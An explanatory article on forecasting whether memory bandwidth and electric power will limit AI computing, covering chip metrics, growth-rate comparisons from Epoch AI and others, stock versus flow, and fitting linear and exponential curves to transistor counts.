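# Forecasting whether bandwidth and power will limit AI computing

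## What the forecast asks and the quantities it uses

Forecasts of AI computing capacity estimate how much calculation the world's AI chips will be able to do in future years, and what might limit it. The chips that train and run systems such as ChatGPT and Claude need memory, cabling, buildings and a great deal of electricity, and the industries that supply these things grow at different speeds. Forecasters therefore try to work out what will run short first, and when, if AI computing keeps growing at its present rate. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, the capacity that chip sales add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

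Much of the argument about what will limit AI computing concerns bandwidth and power. Bandwidth is the speed at which data moves, either between a chip and its memory or from one chip to another. Power is the electricity a data centre can draw. Besides power, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) covered chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and the "latency wall", a limit on training runs that comes from unavoidable delays in the computation.

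Whether bandwidth and power will limit AI computing matters because forecasts of AI capability depend heavily on forecasts of compute, meaning computing work or capacity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is based on the premise that growth in compute is the key to AI progress, with algorithms and data as important additions. If that is right, anyone who extends a trend in AI capability to 2030 also makes two large assumptions, that the chips will exist and that there will be electricity to run them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimated in July 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, but US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. A compute shortage would probably not slow progress by the same proportion. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla expect small, cheap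 models to keep catching up quickly with the best large ones, which would reduce the effect on everyday users.

### How a data centre does AI work

An AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, has about a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying the weights by numbers that represent the user's text and adding up the results. Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do this. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor hold the weights. The chip copies weights from the stacks to its arithmetic units, which do the multiplying and adding, and then writes some of the results back to the stacks.

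One chip is rarely enough. Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which is too little to hold Kimi K2.6, so the operator has to split the model among several chips that pass partial results to each other over links. Chips exchange data faster when they are close together, so Nvidia puts 72 Rubin GPUs in a single rack, a cabinet about the size of a large fridge.

Chips packed this tightly are hard to cool. In Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Ben Cottier and Yafah Edelman describe the previous generation of this rack as a little over two metres tall, with processors that together draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a non-AI data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to a water loop, which releases it outdoors.

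Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs use about 40% of a data centre's power. Other processors, storage, network switches, cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for the rest. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the power rating of each one therefore greatly underestimates the data centre's total power use.

### Operations, bytes and watts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is how many of these a chip can do per second. A Rubin GPU does 17.5 petaFLOP/s, or 17.5 million billion operations per second, on 8-bit numbers. The same chip has different speeds for different number formats because longer formats are more precise but take more storage and computing, as Epoch AI notes in its database of AI chips. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4 petaFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 50 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, though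 the 4-bit figure also counts operations that the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. If an old chip's 16-bit speed is compared with a new chip's 4-bit speed, much of the apparent growth comes from the change in number format.

FLOP without the "per second" measures an amount of work. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs could do that many 8-bit operations in a little over eight days if every chip ran constantly at its rated speed, though chips don't in practice. To add up chips of different kinds, forecasters often count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, the Nvidia GPU behind the 2023 surge in AI computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025.

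Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. At that speed, the chip takes 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so it can do this about 67 times a second. That can be very slow for a chatbot, as the next part explains.

Interconnect bandwidth is the same measure for data that travels between chips, racks or data centres. A Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes per second with the other chips in its rack. Its connection to the wider network runs at 0.45 terabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions. A GPU therefore reads a neighbour's memory several times more slowly than its own, and memory in another rack at less than a fortieth of the speed of its own.

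Watts measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. One gigawatt, ten times as much as that site draws, would serve around a million US homes, and AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Watt-hours measure energy, which is power multiplied by time. The 100-megawatt site uses 2,400 megawatt-hours if it runs at full power for a day. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Energy use determines the fuel bill and most of the emissions. Available power determines whether an operator can switch on more chips at a given moment, and forecasts of limits are mostly in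 watts.

### Training, inference, prefill and decode

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Inference is the use of the finished model. Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 operations for a recent leading training run and about 10^14 for one chatbot reply, so a training run takes roughly as many operations as a trillion replies.

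Training is a continuous load, while inference peaks when people are awake, as Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, explained in an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Heim prefers instead to divide compute into what companies use for research and development and what they use to serve customers. Final training runs are a modest part of the research and development share, since companies also use a lot of compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release.

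Inference has two stages, which strain different parts of the chip. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) liken prefill to training, since both process many tokens in parallel and are often limited by arithmetic speed. Decode is limited by memory, because each new token requires reading the weights and the stored results from all the earlier text, but relatively little arithmetic. If weights filled a Rubin GPU's memory and each token needed all of them, the chip could produce no more than 67 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic units were. Operators therefore serve many users in the same pass, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for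 each of them.

In Emberson and Sevilla's calculation, prefill needs far more time for arithmetic than for data movement, and decode needs far more for data movement. Their example is a rack of 72 GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one before Rubin, running Kimi K2.6. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, their formulas give about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of data movement for prefill. For decode, they give about 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and more than 900 of data movement.

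### The smallest-input rule

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total output, so that more of any other input would not help. For AI computing the rule is

usable compute = the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount of that input needed per unit of compute).

The division makes different resources comparable by converting each one, such as gigawatts of power or stacks of memory, into the number of chips it could support.

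This toy case has three inputs, with invented supplies. Each chip needs roughly what a Rubin chip does: eight HBM stacks, as Ma and Patterson list, and the 2.5 kilowatts worked out above.

| Input | Supply this year | Needed per chip | Chips it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 10 million | 1 | 10 million |
| HBM stacks | 72 million | 8 | 9 million |
| Power | 20 gigawatts | 2.5 kilowatts | 8 million |

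Power is the tightest limit, allowing the world to run 8 million new chips, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s in the 8-bit format. Another 3 million processors would go unused. An additional 2.5 gigawatts would raise the total to 9 million chips, but power beyond that would not help because there would be no memory left for more chips.

If the supply of processors doubled over the next year while power grew by 75% and HBM by 50%, there would be enough processors for 20 million chips, enough power for 14 million and enough memory for 13.5 million. Memory would then be the limit, although it was not the scarcest input a year earlier. Forecasting when an input will become the limit mostly means finding when the number of chips it can support falls below the number the other inputs can support, so small differences in assumed growth can change the answer.

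The comparison should also include demand. If customers wanted only 6 million chips' worth of computing in the first year, none of the three inputs would limit computing, and a forecast of a power shortage would be wrong even if every supply figure were correct.

The same rule applies within a single rack, with time in place of quantity. Emberson and Sevilla assume that a job takes as long as the slower of its two parts, arithmetic or data movement, because the chip can fetch the next piece of the model while it computes on the last. They also assume that operators can start the next users' prefill on arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. At rated speeds, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, memory bandwidth limits the rack until about 870 people share it, and arithmetic limits it beyond that. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the changeover comes at about 130 people. Either constraint can therefore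 limit the same rack, so a claim that memory is the bottleneck needs to specify the workload.

The rule's weakest input is the amount needed per unit, which the toy example holds fixed but engineers keep changing. Newer chips do more operations per watt, and software gets more output from the same hardware. For example, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Even a forecast that projects supplies carefully will tend to predict a shortage too early if it holds the amount needed per unit at today's value.

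### Three meanings of "limit"

People who disagree about whether power or bandwidth "limits" AI are often using the word differently.

A limit can be physical, meaning that no amount of money removes it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message from Texas to New York takes around 12.5 milliseconds. That delay is negligible to someone waiting ten seconds for a chatbot's answer. But the steps of a training run must happen in sequence, so these delays add up and cause the latency wall.

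More often, a limit means a supply that grows too slowly. American electricity is the standard example. Projects are held up in the queue to join the grid, because operators must study each new plant or data centre before connecting it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* makes clear that the country has not run out of energy. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005, and the wait has since risen to 55 months. Heim describes similar delays elsewhere in the supply chain. Makers of gas turbines had seen a flat market for a decade before AI companies placed enormous orders, and memory makers lack the clean rooms to expand. Limits of this kind end at some date, which money can sometimes bring forward. xAI, for example, got a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

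In the remaining sense, a limit is a price that nobody will pay. Electricity looks much less likely to be a limit of this kind, because it costs little compared with the chips that use it. Ostrovsky reasons that operators who can afford the hardware will probably pay what it takes to power it. That is a good argument against a price limit, but a forecaster can accept it and still expect several years of tight supply, because operators would still have to wait for grid connections.

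Shortages may not show up in prices at first, either. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak times. Heim thinks AI companies currently prefer rationing to raising prices, so that everybody keeps some access. Episodes like this are decent evidence that compute was short that spring, but they don't show whether processors, memory or power was the cause, since customers would see the same message in each case.

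## Choosing which trend to measure

Published growth rates for AI memory bandwidth range from about 1.2× to more than 4× a year. The low figures are for bandwidth per chip, and the high one is for the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped. Both are reasonable estimates, but a forecaster who confuses them can get the date of a memory shortage wrong by years.

Researchers also quote growth in different units, so forecasters need to convert the rates before comparing them. If a quantity grows by a factor F over n years, its annual growth factor is F^(1/n). If it doubles every T years, its annual growth factor is 2^(1/T).

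### Published rates on one scale

The longest series starts in 1998, when Yann LeCun trained LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995, when they pointed out that if two speeds grow exponentially at different rates, the gap between them grows exponentially too.

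Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Ma and Patterson give figures only for Nvidia's GPUs, from 2012 to 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers whole machines, and two Epoch AI estimates add up the chips of all the main designers.

| Source | What grows | Years | Published rate | Growth per year |
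|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Arithmetic speed, one chip | 20 years from 1998 | 3.0× every two years | 1.73× |
| | Memory bandwidth, one chip | | 1.6× every two years | 1.26× |
| | Interconnect bandwidth | | 1.4× every two years | 1.18× |
| Epoch AI | Arithmetic speed, one chip, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | Doubles every 2.3 years | 1.35× |
| | Memory bandwidth, one chip | | Doubles every 4.1 years | 1.18× |
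| Ma and Patterson | Arithmetic speed, one Nvidia GPU, 64-bit | 2012–2022 | 80× in ten years | 1.55× |
| | Memory bandwidth, one Nvidia GPU | | 17× in ten years | 1.33× |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Arithmetic speed, leading machines, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | Doubles every 9 months | 2.5× |
| Epoch AI | Arithmetic speed, all AI chips sold | Since 2022 | 3.3× a year | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI | Memory bandwidth, all AI chips shipped | Since 2022 | 4.1× a year | 4.1× |

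In all three single-chip studies, bandwidth grows more slowly than arithmetic speed, but the studies differ on how fast the gap widens. The gap doubles every 2.2 years at Gholami and colleagues' rates, every 4.5 years at Ma and Patterson's, and every 5.2 years at Epoch AI's.

### Which chip, and which number format

Number formats probably account for some of that disagreement. Epoch AI's rate of 1.35× is for 32-bit arithmetic only. Chips have meanwhile gained special circuits for shorter numbers, and Epoch AI estimates that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic brought a further tenfold speedup. Spread over 20 years, that adds a factor of 1.12 a year, which would raise 1.35× to 1.52×. If Gholami and colleagues' series includes the switch, it explains a little under half of the difference. The choice of chips and the earlier start may explain the rest.

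Ma and Patterson's 64-bit growth rate is a poor guide to AI because 64-bit numbers are mainly used in scientific computing. An H100 runs about 30 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, a gain that would take eleven years at the 32-bit growth rate. Shorter numbers also reduce the load on memory, because an 8-bit number takes up one byte instead of four. But arithmetic speeds up thirtyfold while the memory needed per number falls only fourfold, so the chip depends more on its memory than it does with 32-bit numbers.

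The trend also depends on which chips are measured. Ma and Patterson's bandwidth figure corresponds to a doubling every 2.4 years, faster than the range of three to five years that Epoch AI calculated for its 47 chips. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been near the front of the market, and a trend fitted to leading chips can easily be steeper than one fitted to all chips.

Recent leading chips have improved faster still. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications and test results from a chip research firm, gives the H100 a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and Rubin, about four years younger, 19.2. That is growth of 1.55× a year, above every single-chip bandwidth rate in the table. Over the same years, 8-bit arithmetic speed rose from about 2 to 17.5 petaFLOP/s, or 1.72× a year. The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth is therefore still growing, but it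 now takes about six years to double. These rates come from only two chips, and another pair would give somewhat different ones.

The growth rate of interconnect bandwidth depends on the type of link measured. In Epoch AI's data, PCI Express, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its other parts, went from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, or 1.12× a year. Nvidia's H100 GPU also has NVLink, the company's own connection between GPUs, which runs at 900 gigabytes per second. A chart that starts with PCI Express and ends with NVLink shows growth of 1.32× a year, but much of that comes from switching to a different type of link.

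### More chips as well as better ones

The rates for all chips are so much larger because they combine growth in the number of chips with growth in the performance of each. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of leading machines grows 2.5× a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6×.

Dividing the 4.1× growth in shipped bandwidth by a single-chip rate can misstate how fast the number of chips grew. Single-chip studies usually date a chip by its release, while shipments follow what customers buy, and customers can move to a new generation all at once. The yearly tripling in the number of chips implied by a 1.3× single-chip rate may therefore be wrong.

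Epoch AI's sales estimates allow a direct check. The example below counts only Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, and uses SemiAnalysis' bandwidth figure for each. It follows Epoch AI in assuming that H200s made up 85% of combined H100 and H200 sales in early 2025.

| | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 551,000 | 850,000 | 1.5× |
| Average bandwidth per chip | 3.35 TB/s | 6.7 TB/s | 2.0× |
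| Total bandwidth sold | 1.8 million TB/s | 5.7 million TB/s | 3.1× |

Better chips contributed more than extra chips that year because the B200 had just gone on sale. In a year between chip generations, extra chips would contribute more. The arithmetic capacity of the same chips grew 3.0×, so bandwidth kept pace, partly because the H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100 but counts as the same amount of compute. A forecaster who assumed the historical memory wall would continue would have expected bandwidth to fall behind.

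### Stock and flow

A stock is the total installed at a date, and a flow is the amount added in a period. If sales grow by the same factor every year, the stock soon grows by that factor too, and the difference hardly matters. It matters when growth changes speed. The 2.5× yearly growth in quarterly additions of compute, for example, followed growth of about 6× in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. This simplified version starts from nothing and sells one unit in the first year:

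| Year | Sold that year | Growth in sales | Total installed | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 93.75 | 2.5× | 153.25 | 2.6× |

The stock of AI compute keeps growing faster than sales for years after sales growth slows, so someone who tracked only the stock would be late to notice a slowdown. Something like this happened in 2025, when the world's stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7×, by Epoch AI's estimate.

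Stocks and flows are easy to mix up because headlines often describe a stock with a growth rate that comes from a flow. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3× a year, with a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×, is presented as growth in "total available computing capacity", but the researchers fitted it to quarterly sales. Their data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. They judge the omission of earlier sales harmless because those companies made up less than 10% of production at that point. The three companies' share of the running total was indeed 9%, but they accounted for about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. Adding them that year could have made sales growth look too fast, but it probably made little difference, since Nvidia's sales, which the data cover throughout, grew 3.2× a year between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025.

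A forecaster needs the flow of new chips to predict a memory limit, because each new chip needs new HBM, and the stock of running chips to predict a power limit, because every chip still running draws electricity.

Epoch AI ignores chip retirement because compute grows much faster than chips wear out. That is reasonable for now. If sales grow 2.5× a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of everything ever sold. At 1.3× a year, they would make up 35%. A forecast that a shortage will slow growth therefore needs to account for retirement.

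### Peak speed, watts and dollars

Nearly all these series use peak figures from manufacturers' datasheets. Epoch AI's 2023 study cites estimates that training an AI model uses between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak speed. If that percentage stayed constant, the work done would grow as fast as peak speed, but if it rose from 20% to 70% over five years, the annual growth factor for work done would be 1.28 times the one for peak speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips using an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines that index with chip sales to get the growth in capacity to run AI agents mentioned earlier. A later section covers how far low bandwidth slows real models.

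In a 2023 study, Epoch AI found that arithmetic speed per watt doubled every three years, or grew 1.26× a year. This is the relevant rate for forecasting whether power will be a limit. If the stock of compute grows 2.5× a year and efficiency grows 1.26×, the electricity it needs roughly doubles every year.

Growth in performance per dollar again depends on whether we measure the best chip or the average one. Epoch AI divides the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, so popular chips count for more. To compare formats, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. A dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.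 A two-year chart that ended in mid-2024 would have missed nearly all of this improvement. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, the best value of the chips covered, still gave about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

Bandwidth per chip and total bandwidth both rose quickly, but each unit of HBM bandwidth became more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that the price per gigabyte per second of HBM bandwidth rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make. For ordinary server memory, the price per gigabyte per second fell to 0.45 of its 2022 level by 2025.

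### How Epoch AI estimated the bandwidth shipped

No one publishes the total bandwidth of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimated it from sales and specifications. The steps it took show how much a smooth trend line can depend on judgement.

It began with its own estimates of how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei shipped each quarter. It based these largely on company revenue and analysts' reports, so each estimate has a range. For the H100 and H200 in the first quarter of 2024, the middle estimate is 551,000 chips, with a range of 467,000 to 647,000.

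It then multiplied each count by the chip's memory bandwidth. Most of the bandwidth figures come from datasheets, but those for Huawei's Ascend and Amazon's Trainium chips come from public reporting. Where a chip came in several versions, the researchers used the figure for the most popular one, or an average if they couldn't tell which that was.

Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI had to estimate how they were split. It assumed that the H200's share followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. Three numbers define the curve: the date when the share reached about half, the speed of the changeover, and the level where the share settled. The researchers drew many sets of these numbers at random and gave more weight to those that agreed with six pieces of public evidence. Four are estimates of the H200's share, at about 5%, 25%, 55%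 and 85% in successive quarters from spring 2024 to early 2025. The other two are totals of about 2 million H200s produced and 4 million chips of both types sold outside China by October 2025.

The 25% is a guess based on a report from the research firm TrendForce that the H200's share was still "limited", which could also mean 10% or 40%. The guess doesn't matter much, because even a true share of 50% that quarter would have made the bandwidth of those chips only about 10% higher.

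Epoch AI accounted for uncertainty in chip shipments with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run drew a shipment figure for every chip from that chip's range. The median result was about 70 million terabytes per second of bandwidth shipped since 2022, growing 4.1× a year. When the researchers varied which versions of each chip had sold, 90% of the results lay between 68 and 75 million, with growth between 4.0× and 4.5×.

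That narrow range reflects uncertainty about chip versions. The wider range for compute, 2.7× to 4.1×, reflects the scatter of quarterly sales around a fitted line. Because the two ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty, they cannot settle whether bandwidth outgrew compute. The growth rates also measure different things, since the headline 4.1× for bandwidth describes a running total that starts in 2022, while the 3.3× for compute describes sales.

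The series leaves out smaller designers such as Groq and Cerebras. It counts chips when they ship, although some wait months for a data centre and some may never run, and it doesn't subtract old chips. It also adds up peak figures. Epoch AI calls the total a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models, but the total includes chips that companies use for training.

### Checklist for reading a trend chart

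- Does the line follow one chip, one machine or every chip sold? For a total, look for separate figures on the number of chips and the performance of each.
- If it follows one chip, is that the best on the market, the average of those released, or the average of those people bought?
- Is it a stock or a flow? Compare flows with factory output and stocks with power supply.
- Which number format does the arithmetic speed refer to, and does it stay the same from the first point to the last?
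- Are the figures peak or achieved? If achieved, on what program?
- For growth per dollar, whose price is it, and has the chart allowed for inflation? For growth per watt, check whether the watts include cooling and the rest of the building.
- Which years does it cover, and does either end fall in a boom or just before a new chip generation? Try dropping the first year and see how far the rate moves.
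- What does the error range cover? A narrow one may reflect doubt about a single input.
- Which points did someone measure, and which did they infer from revenue or news reports?

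## Fitting a curve and finding the crossing date

After collecting a data series, a forecaster chooses which curve to extend, and that choice can change the answer more than the data do. Nvidia's data-centre chips went from 54 billion transistors in 2020 to 336 billion in 2026. A straight line through the counts reaches one trillion in 2040, while an exponential curve through the same counts reaches it in 2029.

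### Three curves and their formulas

A linear curve adds the same amount every year, while an exponential curve multiplies by the same factor every year. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential one, then levels off at a ceiling. In the table, y₀ is today's value, n is the number of years from now, and L is the limit whose crossing date the forecaster wants.

| Curve | Value after n years | Years until it reaches L |
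|---|---|---|
| Linear, adding b a year | y₀ + b × n | (L − y₀) ÷ b |
| Exponential, with growth factor g | y₀ × gⁿ | ln(L ÷ y₀) ÷ ln(g) |
| Logistic, with ceiling K and early growth rate r | K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ y₀ − 1) × e^(−rn)) | ln[L(K − y₀) ÷ (y₀(K − L))] ÷ r, or never if L is at or above K |

ln is the natural logarithm, though the exponential formula works with any base because it divides one logarithm by another. The rate r corresponds to a growth factor of e^r in the early years.

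Suppose a quantity is now 10 and the limit is 80. If it grows by 10 a year, it reaches the limit in seven years, and if it doubles every year, it takes three. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and an early rate that would double it every year, it takes a little over five.

Exponential growth makes the date fairly insensitive to the limit. If the true limit is 160 instead of 80, the linear forecast moves from seven years to fifteen, but the exponential one moves by only one doubling time, from three years to four. A forecaster who expects compute to grow 2.5× a year can therefore be wrong by a factor of two about the supply of memory or power and miss the date by only nine months, but an error in the growth factor shifts the date more.

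Most limits on AI computing also grow. If the limit multiplies by h each year, demand grows relative to it by a factor of g ÷ h, so the formula becomes ln(L ÷ y₀) ÷ ln(g ÷ h). Demand that starts at a quarter of supply and grows 2.5× a year would reach a fixed supply in 1.5 years, but would take 2.7 years to reach a supply growing 1.5× a year. If supply grows as fast as demand, demand never reaches it.

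### Fitting on a log scale

To fit an exponential curve, the forecaster takes the logarithm of every value and fits a straight line to the results. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a constant growth factor becomes a constant slope. The usual method is least squares, which picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible:

slope = sum of (t − average t) × (v − average v) ÷ sum of (t − average t)²

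Here t is the year and v is the logarithm of the value. With base-10 logarithms, the growth factor is 10 raised to the power of the slope. For a linear fit, v is the value and the slope is the amount added each year.

Fitting on a log scale also changes how much each error counts. A 10% miss is 34 billion transistors on the 2026 chip but about 5 billion on the 2020 chip, so the newest points dominate a fit on the ordinary scale. On the log scale both misses count the same, which suits a series where measurement errors and market shocks are usually proportional to size.

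Residuals are the gaps between the data points and the fitted curve. Their order is more informative than their size. If the curve has the right shape, the residuals switch between positive and negative with no pattern. If the first and last points sit above the curve and the middle ones below it, actual growth bends upward more than the curve does. On a log scale, the opposite pattern is often the earliest sign that exponential growth is slowing.

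### When will a chip have a trillion transistors?

Tom's Hardware reports 54 billion transistors for Nvidia's 2020 A100 (*Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*) and 80 billion for the 2022 H100 (*Nvidia Reveals Hopper H100 GPU With 80 Billion Transistors*). Nvidia gives 208 billion for Blackwell, announced in 2024, and 336 billion for Rubin in 2026.

Both fits are easier if we measure time from 2023, the middle of the period. The four years are then −3, −1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20.

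For the linear fit, the average count is 169.5 billion transistors. The sum in the slope formula is (−3 × 54) + (−1 × 80) + (1 × 208) + (3 × 336) = 974, so the slope is 974 ÷ 20 = 48.7 billion transistors a year. One trillion is 830.5 billion above the average, so the line reaches it 830.5 ÷ 48.7 = 17.1 years after 2023, in early 2040.

For the exponential fit, the base-10 logarithms of the counts in billions are 1.732, 1.903, 2.318 and 2.526, with an average of 2.120. The same weighted sum comes to 2.797, which gives a slope of 0.1398 and a growth factor of 10^0.1398, or 1.38× a year. One trillion is 1,000 billion, whose logarithm is 3, and the line reaches 3 at (3 − 2.120) ÷ 0.1398 = 6.3 years after 2023, in spring 2029. Starting from Rubin's actual count with the formula in the table gives almost the same date: ln(1,000 ÷ 336) ÷ ln(1.38) = 3.4 years after 2026.

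| Chip | Transistors (billions) | Linear fit | Gap | Exponential fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | 54 | 23 | +31 | 50 | +8% |
| H100, 2022 | 80 | 121 | −41 | 96 | −16% |
| B200, 2024 | 208 | 218 | −10 | 182 | +14% |
| Rubin, 2026 | 336 | 316 | +20 | 346 | −3% |

R², the most common measure of fit, is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. It is 0.94 for the line and 0.97 for the exponential. Both values indicate a good fit, so R² does not help choose between the curves. The residuals are more useful. For the line, they run plus, minus, minus, plus, which is the pattern a line leaves when growth bends upward. For the exponential, they alternate in sign.

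With only four points, a pattern in the residuals could still be luck, so another test is to extend both curves back to an earlier chip. Nvidia's previous data-centre chip, the V100 of 2017, had 21.1 billion transistors. The exponential curve gives 19 billion for that year, while the straight line gives minus 123 billion and doesn't reach zero until the middle of 2019. Adding the V100 to the data and fitting again moves the exponential date by only about two months, but it moves the linear date from 2040 to late 2046, which makes the linear forecast unreliable.

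Another check is to fit both curves to the first three chips and see how well they predict the newest one. For 2026, the line predicts 268 billion transistors, which is 20% too low, and the exponential predicts 372 billion, which is 11% too high. The exponential is again more accurate, but its error is on the optimistic side.

The A100 and H100 each have one die, the single piece of silicon that holds the processor. Blackwell and Rubin have two dies in one package, each about as large as chipmaking machines can print. The transistor count rose 2.6-fold between the H100 and the B200, but a factor of two came from the second die. The counts per die are 54, 80, 104 and 168 billion, which is growth of only 1.20× a year. If Nvidia keeps to two dies, each needs 500 billion transistors for the package to reach a trillion, which happens in 2032 on that trend. With four dies, each needs 250 billion,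 and the date is 2028.

The exponential fit describes the past better, and the 2040 date is hard to defend. But the 2029 date depends on Nvidia continuing both to add silicon to the package and to shrink transistors, and physical limits on either could slow growth below the exponential.

The crossing date also depends on what counts as a chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* puts the transistors in Rubin's HBM at another 2.5 trillion, so a forecaster who counts everything in the package would find that the total has already passed one trillion.

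The date also refers to announcements, and sales come later. In Epoch AI's estimates, sales of the B200 begin in the last quarter of 2024. Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Chips with the forecast number of transistors will probably not be running in data centres until at least several months after the date from the fit.

### Slow exponential growth is not linear growth

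Growth by any constant factor above 1 is exponential, even at 1.2× or 1.3× a year. People often call such slow growth "linear", especially when they compare memory bandwidth with the faster growth of arithmetic speed. At the rate Gholami and colleagues give for memory bandwidth per chip, 1.26× a year, bandwidth grows 100-fold in 20 years. If it gained the same amount every year as in the first, it would grow only about sixfold.

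Exponential growth is easy to mistake for linear growth because the two curves are almost the same over a short period. Growth of 1.26× a year doubles a quantity in three years, while adding 26% of the starting amount each year raises it by 78%. On an ordinary scale, a slow exponential looks flat beside a fast one. On a log scale, every exponential is a straight line, and statisticians call the fitting method "log-linear regression", the name Epoch AI uses for its exponential fit to chip sales.

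Dividing each year's value by the one before distinguishes exponential growth from linear growth. The ratio stays the same if growth is exponential and falls towards 1 if it is linear. For example, a series that starts at 100 and adds 26 each year has ratios of 1.26, 1.21, 1.17 and so on. If a new kind of model needs five times today's bandwidth per chip, chips would reach that level in seven years at a steady 1.26× a year, but would take more than fifteen years if bandwidth grew linearly, by 26% of today's value each year.

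### Changing the starting year

Exponential forecasts can differ greatly depending on the starting year chosen for the fit. Epoch AI's estimate that the compute of chips sold grows 3.3× a year starts from 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You started from 2024 and got about 2.5×. Over four years, 3.3× a year multiplies sales by 119, and 2.5× a year multiplies them by 39.

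Disagreement about the growth factor matters much more for forecasting how much compute will exist in 2030 than for forecasting when a shortage will begin. If a supply chain could support 100 times today's sales, growth of 3.3× a year would reach that limit in 3.9 years, and growth of 2.5× a year would reach it in 5.0 years.

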